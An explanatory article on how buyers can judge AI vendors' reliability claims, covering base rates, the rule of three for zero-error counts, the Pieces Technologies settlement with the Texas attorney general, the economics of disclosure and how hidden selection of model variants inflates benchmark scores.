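# How buyers should weigh AI reliability claims they cannot check

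## What AI vendors claim and what a reliability figure means

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually tell buyers how well the systems work, often with a figure such as 98% accuracy, fewer than one error in 100,000, or a higher score than a competitor's. A reliability claim is a vendor's statement about how often an AI system is right, fails or behaves safely. Hospitals, banks and government departments rely partly on such claims when they buy, journalists repeat them, and regulators sometimes have to decide whether they are true. Many of these people never see the evidence. A claim is unverifiable for anyone who cannot inspect or reproduce the evidence at the time they must decide. It may still be true, and a hospital's engineers may be able to check a figure that a reporter cannot.

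AI vendors state accuracy or error rates, compare their products with rivals or people, and make claims about safety, sometimes all in one announcement. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment, announced that it had generated more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients (Pieces Technologies, 2023). It reported a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%, using "hallucination" to mean incorrect or misleading output. For comparison, it noted that some studies had found serious factual errors in as many as 10% of ordinary records. It also presented the milestone as a demonstration of what "safe applied clinical generative AI" could do.

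The error rate is the easiest of these to establish, since it needs only a count of outputs, a count of errors and a rule for what counts as an error. A comparison needs two error rates measured the same way. Pieces' comparison doesn't meet that standard, because a patient's whole record is usually much longer than a summary, and what the studies counted as serious may not match what the company counted as severe. Comparisons with rivals are harder to establish. TORTUS, which sells software that listens to medical consultations and writes the notes, calls itself the "safest" supplier of such software on the market, but confirming that would require testing every supplier. Safety claims are harder still, because the harm may be rare or may appear only in conditions that nobody has tried.

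### Why the evidence stays out of sight

Three arrangements commonly limit how well people can check a claim they rely on. Under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a buyer may read the test report but usually cannot show it to anyone else, such as another hospital or a reporter. With a private test set, the vendor publishes the score but not the questions, so nobody else can repeat the test. In a closed demonstration, the vendor shows the product working on inputs the vendor picked, so the audience learns little about how it performs on others.

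Vendors have decent reasons for keeping some of their evidence private. A detailed test report can show competitors how a product works and where it is weak. The evidence for a medical product consists largely of patients' records, which neither the hospital nor the vendor may publish. Privacy rules can hamper even the vendor's own testing. TORTUS wrote in *Hardening The Shell*, an account of its system for correcting hallucinations, that its data-retention policies had made testing technically challenging. Publishing the prompts that get past a safety filter would also help people evade it. Finally, developers train language models on text from the web, so a public test can end up in the training data, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill.

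None of these reasons covers everything a vendor might want to withhold. Patient privacy is a good reason to keep the records closed, but it doesn't justify withholding who checked the summaries, how many they checked, what counted as a severe error and how many severe errors they found. Readers need these facts to interpret the figure, and disclosing them identifies no patients and reveals very little about the software.

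### Accuracy, false alarms and the base rate

A true and well-documented figure can still mislead a reader who mistakes what it measures. This happens most easily with detectors, which are systems that sort cases into positive and negative, such as fraud or no fraud, or tumour or no tumour. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system sorts correctly. It doesn't distinguish between missed cases (positives the system passes over) and false alarms (negatives it flags), although these errors have quite different consequences. How useful a given accuracy is depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of positives among the cases the system will process.

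Suppose software for spotting fraudulent invoices correctly classifies 98% of the fraudulent ones and 98% of the honest ones. A company runs it on 100,000 invoices, 2% of which are fraudulent. The software flags 1,960 of the 2,000 fraudulent invoices and misses 40. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 98,000 honest invoices, which is another 1,960. The company's auditors therefore receive 3,920 flagged invoices, half of which are honest.

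The vendor told no lie. The 98% describes what happens to an invoice whose status somebody already knows. The auditors start from the other end, with an alarm in hand, and want to know how likely it is to be right. To get from the vendor's figures to theirs, write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of positives that the system catches and *f* for the share of negatives that it wrongly flags:

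share of alarms that are right = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With *s* at 98% and *f* at 2% throughout, the base rate alone moves the result from excellent to nearly useless.

| Base rate | True alarms per 100,000 cases | False alarms per 100,000 cases | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 10% | 9,800 | 1,800 | 16% |
| 2% | 1,960 | 1,960 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 1,998 | 95% |

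A vendor who tests on a set of invoices that is half fraudulent and half honest can therefore truthfully report that 98% of alarms were right, but a buyer with 2% fraud will see a much lower percentage. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide when positives are rare. Software that never raised an alarm would be right on 98% of this company's invoices, the same accuracy as the detector.

When a condition is very rare, the share of positive results that are right depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. *The First Positive* (2022) works through a medical test for a condition that one person in 250,000 has. If the test never gives a false alarm, every positive result is right, but if it gives one for every 13,000 people without the condition, only 4.9% are. Missing a tenth of true cases as well lowers that share only to 4.5%. A buyer who wants to detect something rare should therefore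 ask about false alarms first. The buyer should also ask how many negative cases the vendor tested, because the difference between no false alarms in 13,000 and one in 13,000 is a single case.

### What a count of zero can support

Vendors of good products often find few or no errors in testing and want to state an error rate. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three shows how low a rate they can claim when they find none. If they check *n* outputs and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 3/*n*.

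If each output has the same chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of *n* correct outputs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. At any higher error rate, the chance would be smaller. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

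Medicine used this rule long before AI did. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their series of keyhole operations. They said it was valid for more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a lower one.

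The same arithmetic applies to AI safety tests, in which testers send a model a fixed list of harmful requests and count how often it complies. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts is consistent with a true rate as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174, and zero in 2,100 is consistent with a rate as high as one in 701. The paper also reports that a model that gives harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would pass a 313-prompt test without a failure 73% of the time. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%, but the largest of the eight test suites reviewed had 2,100. For a harm rate of one in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have more than that.

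Showing that an error rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 checked outputs with no errors. If the check finds one error, the number required rises to about 474,000.

These are minimum figures, because the rule assumes that the outputs are independent, that they resemble those the buyer will get, and that the checker notices every error. For the last assumption, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they studied, whenever they report a count of zero. If reviewers catch only half of the severe errors, the 300,000 becomes 600,000.

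Test attempts are often not independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) includes an audit of zero or near-zero results that AI developers had reported. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a Google report on Gemini allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the difficulty of the challenge. Thirty attempts at one task give a reader much less information than one attempt at each of thirty tasks, so a buyer can't simply use any of these counts as *n*. According to the audit, a 0% reported without a denominator or rounding convention may not even mean that nothing went wrong. Two failures in 500 attempts, for example, is a rate of 0.4%, which rounds to 0%.

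The bound can also understate a product's reliability, because the test rules out only higher error rates and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which describes how drug-safety specialists use the rule under regulatory guidance, notes that it can suggest some side effects are more frequent than they are. A vendor who has found no errors in 3,000 outputs may well have a product that errs once in a million, but doesn't yet have grounds to advertise that rate.

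### Pieces Technologies and the Texas attorney general

Pieces gave hospitals a 2023 figure of under 0.1% for severe errors. Supporting it would take about 3,000 checked summaries without a severe error, which is a modest amount of work. The company's chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, added that it was "on track" for less than one severe error in a million summaries. Supporting that rate would take three million summaries without a severe error, three times as many as the software had written at the time.

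By 2024 the company was advertising something in between. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* gives the claims as a critical hallucination rate below 0.001% and a severe hallucination rate below one per 100,000, which are the same rate. Both are a hundred times lower than the severe rate of the year before. Amarasingham had said that the error rate was falling fast, but a reader cannot tell from these two figures alone whether the software improved that much or the company changed what it counted as severe or how it looked for errors.

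Pieces had produced enough summaries for a proper test. Fierce Healthcare put the total at more than 5.4 million, and 300,000 is under 6% of that. Those 5.4 million would contain at most 54 severe errors at the advertised rate and at most 5,400 at the 2023 rate. But checking summaries takes much longer than generating them. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of AI-written medical summaries, calls for at least two independent experts on each review. If an expert needs five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's chart, reviewing 300,000 summaries twice would take 50,000 hours, well over twenty years of full-time work for one person.

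Pieces Technologies' 2023 announcement gave the number of summaries generated but not the number checked. It quoted a hospital executive who cited the low percentage of edits clinicians made. This is weak evidence, because a busy doctor may leave a wrong sentence in place without comparing it with the chart. In a hospital pilot that TechTarget reported on, the software wrote 1,274 daily summaries in ten weeks and physicians gave safety feedback on 100, which gives an idea of the usual gap between summaries generated and checked. If the physicians had found no severe errors in those 100, the rule of three would have put the upper bound on the severe error rate at 3%.

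The error rate in that pilot also depends on what counts as an error. Physicians noted omissions in 25% of the summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators then judged that it posed no risk. A vendor could defend an error rate of 25%, 2% or zero from the same 100 summaries. Abridge, another maker of clinical note software, concedes that many statements in AI-written notes are at the boundary of "reasonable inferences". Reliability figures also depend on whether the vendor counts individual hallucinations or whole consultations. TORTUS reported that its correction system removed 92.7% of detected hallucinations, but fully cleaned up only 81% of the consultations that contained any. Both figures leave out undetected hallucinations.

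On 18 September 2024, the Office of the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data in real time. The office said its investigation had found that the advertised metrics were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals" about accuracy and safety. In its press release, the office gave no error rate of its own and did not describe how investigators had reached their view.

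The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a set of promises about future conduct, with no financial penalty. It resolved allegations under the state's deceptive trade practices law, which is related to the rules that require advertisers to hold evidence for objective claims. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, Pieces must state clearly what any advertised metric means and how it calculated the number. It must also give customers documentation on the kinds of data and models behind its products, their intended uses, their known or reasonably knowable limitations and risks to patients, and the misuses that make errors more likely. The agreement runs for five years, though the company says the attorney general can rescind it on request after one year.

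Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) quotes its reply at length. The company accused the attorney general of misrepresenting the agreement, which it said never mentioned product safety and dealt only with how the company reported hallucination rates within its own severity classification. It also said that no industry-wide classification existed for hallucinations in hospital summaries, and that it had spent several years building one.

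The company has a point about the scope of the agreement. The terms concern disclosure, and the attorney general's announcement went further than they do, although a duty to document risks to patients is fairly close to a safety requirement. The argument about classification helps the company less. If no common standard defines a severe hallucination, a hospital cannot interpret "fewer than one per 100,000" until the company supplies its definition, which is the first thing the agreement requires. It is still unclear whether the rate was accurate. The attorney general's office announced a conclusion without a measurement, the company denied it, and neither published a count of checked summaries.

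The product is still on the market in another form. Dallas Innovates' *Dallas' Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches 'SmarterNotes' Clinical AI Solution* reports that the buyer has built the Pieces note-taking technology into a new product.

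## How much a seller's word should change a buyer's mind

A hospital reading Pieces' advertised error rate had no count of the summaries checked, so it knew only that the company was making the claim. How much that should change the hospital's mind depends on how often a vendor whose product fell short of the claim would have made it anyway. If such a vendor would have made the claim just as often as one whose product met it, the hospital has learned nothing from it, however precise the figure.

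### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. It is simplest when written with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A vendor is good if its product performs as claimed and bad if it doesn't. When the only evidence is that a vendor makes a claim, the likelihood ratio is the share of good vendors who would make it divided by the share of bad vendors who would.

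Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that a product performs as claimed, which is odds of 0.43. Suppose also that 95% of good vendors and 90% of bad ones would advertise high accuracy. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so the claim raises the odds to 0.45 and the probability to 31%. Now suppose the buyer asks for a refund term that would be expensive for a vendor whose product failed, and that 60% of good vendors and 10% of bad ones would accept it. The likelihood ratio is 6, so a vendor's acceptance raises the original odds to 2.57 and the probability to 72%.

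The same sums are easier to follow as a count of 100 vendors, 30 of them good.

| What the vendor does | Good vendors | Bad vendors | Share who are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims high accuracy | 28.5 | 63 | 31% |
| Makes no such claim | 1.5 | 7 | 18% |
| Accepts the refund term | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| Refuses the refund term | 12 | 63 | 16% |

A real buyer has to guess these shares, but rough guesses are enough to show which evidence is worth pursuing. Even if only 50% of good vendors and 20% of bad ones would accept the refund term, acceptance would still raise the probability to 52%. No plausible guesses would make the advertised accuracy raise it that much. A vendor who repeats the same figure in a brochure, a press release and a sales call has supplied one piece of evidence, so the buyer shouldn't multiply by 1.06 three times.

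Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls news "neutral" if it is equally likely at every level of quality. Such news leaves a buyer's belief unchanged, whatever that belief was.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and reputation

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and doesn't bind the speaker. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course that cheap talk conveys nothing in equilibrium when the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. A vendor who wants the sale whether or not the product works is in that position. If a particular claim did persuade buyers, vendors with bad products would make it too, and buyers would stop believing it.

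*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that people generally share information successfully by talking and the view that talk is never credible. A seller's word can still be credible where the seller's and buyer's interests overlap. A vendor that would lose money supporting an unsuitable customer, for example, has a reason to tell a children's hospital that it has tested its software only on adults. The hospital should probably believe the vendor, since few vendors would say this if it were false. An entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, also called *Cheap Talk* (2018), adds that the more biased an adviser is, the less precise the information the adviser can credibly pass on. Its remedies include consulting more experts and writing a contract.

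A costly signal works because it costs bad vendors more than good ones. Suppose a vendor earns $40,000 from a sale and promises to pay $100,000 if the product misses an agreed error rate. A good product misses it 5% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time. The promise costs the good vendor $5,000 on average and the bad vendor $60,000, so only the good vendor profits from making it. A lavish launch event may cost more than $60,000, but it costs both vendors the same, so it helps buyers tell them apart only if the good vendor expects to earn more from later sales.

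Reputation gives a vendor a reason to be honest only if it has future sales to lose. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, builds on a 1981 model by Klein and Leffler in which prices stay above cost and sellers keep quality high to protect their future profits. The same reasoning applies to honesty. Let *G* be what a vendor gains now by exaggerating, *F* the future profit it would lose if customers found out, and *d* the chance that they do. Exaggeration pays if *G* is greater than *dF*. If the vendor has $200,000 to gain and $2 million to lose, exaggeration pays when the chance of customers finding out is below 10%.

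Buyers of AI products may be unlikely to discover that a reliability claim was false. A hospital that uses 10,000 AI-written summaries a year would expect one severe error every ten years if the rate were one in 100,000. At ten times that rate it would expect one a year, and its doctors might not notice it. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on how buyers learn about quality, describes the same difficulty in older markets. Patients often cannot tell whether the medical staff caused a bad outcome, and experience is of limited use for things people seldom buy. A seller's reputation should therefore count for more when errors are frequent and obvious, as with a transcription tool that garbles names, than when they are rare and hidden.

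### Why buyers might treat silence as bad news

When a vendor can prove its quality cheaply, its failure to do so is also evidence about that quality. Grossman and Milgrom each argued that sellers in such a market will disclose voluntarily, because buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent (Grossman 1981, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*). Economists call this unraveling.

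In a simple example, five vendors sell software that is worth $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000 a year to a hospital, depending on its reliability. Hospitals know there is one vendor at each level but not which is which. Any vendor can prove its level for free, none can fake the proof, and hospitals pay what they expect a product to be worth.

| Step | Vendors still silent | Price a silent vendor gets | Who gains by disclosing |
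|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | $30,000 | The $40,000 and $50,000 vendors |
| 2 | $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 | $20,000 | The $30,000 vendor |
| 3 | $10,000, $20,000 | $15,000 | The $20,000 vendor |
| 4 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Nobody |

At each step, the best of the silent vendors get less than their products are worth, so they disclose. That lowers the average quality of the products from vendors still silent, which gives the next vendor a reason to disclose. In the end only the worst vendor is silent, and hospitals know exactly how good its product is.

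Grossman showed that this doesn't depend on competition. A single seller has a box that can hold 100 apples. The seller may withhold the number of apples inside but may not lie about it. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. Vendors' figures often take this form. A buyer should usually read "over 95% accurate" as 95%, and Pieces' later claim of fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries as about one per 100,000.

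The argument works only if somebody can check the seller's claims. Grossman assumed that buyers could verify a statement after the sale, and that honest sellers would therefore guarantee what they said. Buyers would treat a seller who offered no guarantee as having said nothing. By that standard, they would treat an accuracy figure without evidence or a guarantee as if the seller had not given one.

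Milgrom pointed out a further, stronger assumption, that buyers must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considered a buyer who has time for only a few of the seller's results. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of these. If a vendor shows results for three of its ten comparable tests, a buyer following this rule would assume that the other seven results are no better than the worst of the three.

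### When good vendors stay silent too

Many sellers of decent products disclose nothing. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unraveling and note that it can fail if any one of them is false. Several are doubtful for AI products, and each of those gives buyers a different reason to be cautious about treating a seller's silence as evidence of a bad product.

Disclosure may cost money. Suppose proving quality costs each of the five vendors $12,000. The $50,000 vendor still gains by disclosing, and so does the $40,000 vendor once the price for silent vendors has dropped to $25,000. That price then falls to $20,000. The $30,000 vendor would net only $18,000 by disclosing, so it stays silent with the two worse vendors. In *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, Levin, Peck and Ye (2005) describe the general pattern, in which sellers disclose only if their quality is above some threshold.

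Proving that an AI's hospital summaries have an error rate of one in 100,000 would take about 50,000 hours of expert time, so a small company's failure to do it is hardly evidence against its product. But sending a buyer the definition of "severe error" takes almost no work, so the work involved can't explain a refusal.

The vendor may also have no evidence. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why managers withhold information that would not harm the business if released. In its model, some managers have nothing worth disclosing, and those with bad news can stay silent because outsiders can't tell the two groups apart. Suppose 100 vendors are spread evenly over the five levels and half have never tested their product. The 50 untested vendors, whose products are worth $30,000 on average, stay silent, and so do the 20 tested vendors at the two lowest levels.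 A silent vendor's product is then worth about $25,700 on average, which is much closer to the market average than to the value of the worst products.

A buyer can partly tell these groups apart by asking whether the vendor has measured the error rate. "No" is believable from a new company, but less so from one whose software has written millions of summaries. The vendor may also have chosen not to measure it. In models that Dranove and Jin describe, sellers avoid collecting data so that nobody can ask for it later, and a law requiring disclosure makes them avoid it more. For example, a drug company that had to publish every finding on side effects might run fewer studies of them.

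Rivals may learn from what a vendor publishes, such as a detailed list of the cases in which its model fails. In *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides about a well-known accounting model, Zhu explains that when disclosure helps competitors, investors cannot tell whether a silent company has bad news or has good news that isn't worth giving away. Fear of helping competitors justifies keeping the list from the public, and perhaps from a journalist, but a vendor can show it to a serious buyer under an NDA. If the vendor refuses even that, that fear is a weak explanation.

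Competition can discourage disclosure in another way. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) presents a model in which even a high-quality seller who could prove its quality for free may choose not to. Once buyers know that both products are good, they choose more on price, and both sellers earn less. Hotz and Xiao point out that American car dealers, restaurants and hospitals have all lobbied against compulsory disclosure, which would be hard to explain if all but the worst of them wanted to disclose anyway. Two AI vendors with similar products might both prefer that nobody compared them directly.

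Finally, buyers may not be suspicious enough of silence. If hospitals keep paying a silent vendor the market average, a vendor with a below-average product has no reason to disclose. This is hard to establish from market data, because a silent seller may also have any of the other motives. Three economists therefore tested it in a laboratory, where they could remove those motives.

### The experiment with secret numbers

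Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, recruited 324 people, mostly undergraduates, to play 45 rounds of a game at Harvard Business School. In each round, a computer paired them anonymously and showed one of each pair, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number or say nothing, but could not lie. The other player, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for guessing accurately, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

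This experiment is close to the market with five vendors, but disclosure is free, every sender is informed, and there are no rivals. If unraveling were complete, senders would always report a number of 2 or higher, and receivers would take silence to mean 1. Some groups played without learning the results, with roles either fixed throughout or randomly reassigned each round. Another group changed roles and saw the true number after every round.

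| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
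| Average guess when the sender was silent | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Unraveling started with the highest numbers, as Grossman and Milgrom would expect, but stalled at 2. Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a point too high when senders stayed silent. Senders seem to have understood this. Those in fixed roles estimated that the average guess after silence was 2.27, which was almost exactly right. With guesses that high, a sender with a 2 did better to hide it.

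The mistake was hard to correct. When Jin and colleagues gave some receivers one more turn at ten times the stakes, the receivers lost about the same proportion of their possible earnings as before. After the 45 rounds, the researchers showed other players how often senders in their session had reported each number, but guesses did not fall significantly over the next five rounds. Even people who had hidden low numbers themselves when playing as senders were still too trusting when somebody else was silent.

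Repeated feedback nearly eliminated the error. Over the last 15 rounds, receivers who saw the truth each time guessed 1.50 on average after silence, when the true average was 1.46. Without feedback, the gap between the average guess and the truth over those rounds was still 0.59 in fixed roles and 0.42 in changing roles. Students with feedback learned the truth within minutes, dozens of times. A hospital may buy summary software once in several years and never learn how often it makes severe errors, though a professional buyer is presumably more careful than a student playing for about $27.

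### What sellers do in real markets

Field studies have found the same incomplete disclosure. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, many producers of higher-fat salad dressings left the fat content off the bottle. In a study that Dranove and Jin review, the unlabeled dressings varied widely in fat, so the fattiest were not the only ones without labels. The fattiest dressings lost significant sales once the law required labels. This suggests that some shoppers had not assumed the worst about unlabeled bottles, since they would otherwise have had no reason to switch.

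Films released without advance screenings for critics are closer to an AI product launched without outside tests. Studios tend to skip these screenings for their weaker films, and according to research that Jin and colleagues cite, audiences don't fully infer that an unscreened film is likely to be weak.

The evidence from American health insurers is more mixed. Only about half of health maintenance organisations, which provide care through their own networks of doctors, voluntarily disclosed quality data through the national body that collected it. Some supplied the data but told the body not to publish their results, so the cost of collecting it does not explain their silence. Those that allowed publication scored better on average, but a patient who assumed the worst of every silent insurer would have rejected some that were better than insurers that published.

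Disclosure through a third party isn't always a good sign either. Dranove and Jin report a 2006 study of TRUSTe, which certified websites as trustworthy. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones, apparently because TRUSTe did little to verify them. On those figures, a TRUSTe seal had a likelihood ratio below 1, so a careful user should have trusted a site less for displaying it. Who pays the certifier can also matter.

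### Is secrecy a warning or normal business practice?

A vendor's silence should lower a buyer's estimate of its reliability, but not all the way to the worst in the market, as a strict reading of Grossman and Milgrom would require. In the laboratory, silent senders held 1.7 on average, so always guessing 1 would have been too low by about 0.7, a larger average error than receivers actually made. Across all the groups, a silent sender held a 1 or a 2 in 83% of cases, compared with 40% of all draws, so buyers also shouldn't ignore silence on the grounds that companies routinely keep things confidential.

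Defending secrecy as normal practice amounts to claiming that good vendors withhold evidence about as often as bad ones do, so that the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Sometimes that is true. Suppose 80% of good vendors and 95% of bad ones keep their full test reports private. If the buyer starts, as before, with a 30% chance that the vendor is good, silence lowers that chance only to about 27%. But a vendor in the same market who publishes a report has a 63% chance of being good. The more common secrecy is among bad vendors, the more credit a buyer should give to a vendor who publishes.

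Buyers can also learn more from a vendor's silence by removing the legitimate reasons for it. They can offer to sign an NDA, pay for the test, or ask only for facts that are easy to supply and of little use to a competitor. If 20% of good vendors and 90% of bad ones would still refuse, a refusal lowers the chance that the vendor is good from 30% to 9%.

Pieces' 2023 announcement left out how many summaries anyone had checked, but press releases often omit such details, and a vendor with an excellent answer might have done the same. A hospital has much better reason to doubt a vendor's claim if it asks for that number directly, under an NDA and before signing a contract, and the vendor won't provide it.

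## How benchmark results come to look better than the product

Companies that build general-purpose AI models usually advertise them with results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score on a well-known benchmark is easier to check than Pieces' error rate was, because outsiders can often run the same test. But even an accurately reported score can be higher than the buyer will get in practice. The vendor may have tested many private variants and published only the best result. It may have given the model better software or more computing power than customers will, or tested a version that it doesn't sell. It may have left out benchmarks on which the model did badly, or the training data may have included the test questions. Some of these factors add a point or two to a score, and others have more than doubled it.

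### The best of many private tries

Hidden selection means reporting the best result from several privately tested models, settings or benchmarks without saying how many there were. This raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good, because the top score goes to the variant that was luckiest on the test. A model that would get 80% of all possible questions right may get 78% or 82% on a particular set of 400. The standard error, which is the typical size of this luck, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points.

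How far the top score overstates the truth depends on the number of variants and on how alike they are:

average overstatement = *e* × √(1 − *ρ*) × standard error

Here *e* is the average value of the largest of *k* independent draws from a standard bell curve, and *ρ* is the correlation between the variants' scores. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) splits each variant's luck into a part shared by all variants and a part unique to that variant. A set of easy questions, for example, raises every variant's score equally, so it gives the vendor nothing to gain by choosing among them. The vendor can gain only from the unique part, which makes up a fraction 1 − *ρ* of the variance.

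| Equal variants tested | Overstatement if independent | If correlated at 0.56 | If correlated at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.02 | 0.49 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.66 | 0.79 |

If the vendor in the example reported the best score from 27 independent variants, it would report about 84% for a model whose true accuracy is 80%. If the variants' scores were correlated at 0.56, it would report about 82.7%. On a test of 10,000 questions, the standard error is only 0.4 points, so choosing the best of 27 independent variants would add less than one point to the reported score. Undisclosed selection therefore matters most when the test is short or the vendor claims a narrow lead.

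Variants usually also differ in quality, and choosing the best one is ordinary product development. If the true differences in quality are about as large as the differences due to luck, roughly half of the winner's lead over the average variant is real, and the rest disappears on a fresh test.

### Meta's 27 variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into ratings like those used in chess. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google tested 10 over three months. Providers didn't have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. Most of the paper's authors worked for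 Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google, and they began the study after submitting Cohere's own models to the site.

As an experiment, researchers entered the same model twice under different labels. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was within the expected noise. That is true, but a provider that could publish only the higher score would have used that noise to gain several places without improving the model.

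The two sides disagree more seriously about how much a provider can gain. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but reported inconsistent results: about 100 points from ten variants in one passage of their paper, and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

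The formula supports Arena if the variants are equally good. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 independent variants would gain about 14 points. After 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points, and the best of 27 would gain about 22. That is slightly more than the gap between the two identical copies, so it could still move a model up several places. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require real differences between the variants, and much of it would reflect answers that voters preferred.

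New votes correct for a lucky score, since the provider chose its variant before anyone cast them. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets providers test several private variants, but marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's public release.

### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

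Outsiders rarely know how many variants a vendor tried. Yang and Chen therefore ask how many undisclosed variants a vendor could have tried before its published lead would no longer be statistically supported. They start with *z*, the lead over a rival divided by the standard error of that lead. By the usual 5% standard, a lead from a single try is statistically supported if *z* is above about 1.64, because a model no better than its rival would get that far ahead only 5% of the time.

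A vendor with *k* equally good variants has *k* chances to get that far ahead. If the variants' leads vary independently, the chance that at least one reaches *z* is

1 − Φ(*z*)*ᵏ*

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a single lead stays below *z*. Take a lead with a *z* of 2.61, for which Φ is 0.9955. With 11 variants the chance is just under 5%, and with 12 it is just over. This lead therefore survives 11 hidden tries. It doesn't survive 27, because the best of 27 would get that far ahead by luck about 11% of the time.

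Similar variants have less luck of their own, so the lead survives more tries. Yang and Chen allow for this by making the same calculation for each possible value of the shared luck and averaging the results. They repeat this for different correlations to plot a sensitivity curve of the largest number of hidden tries the lead survives at each one. The *z* of 2.61 belonged to the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. At Yang and Chen's two main example correlations, 0.42 and 0.56, its lead survives 13 to 17 tries. Surviving 27 would require a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs. Nobody outside the company can measure that correlation, but readers can use the curve to see what they would have to believe to trust the lead.

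Even if a vendor's variants give the same answers to most questions, their overall scores may not be closely correlated. In one family of related models, the answers correlated at 0.90 across all questions, but the overall scores correlated at 0.46. The overall score gave equal weight to a mathematics test with 1,319 questions and a general knowledge test with 14,042. Luck affects scores more on a short test, so the mathematics test accounted for 91% of the luck in the overall score, and the variants agreed less on that test. The correlation between scores also depends on what counts as luck. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated the general knowledge test's 57 subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample.

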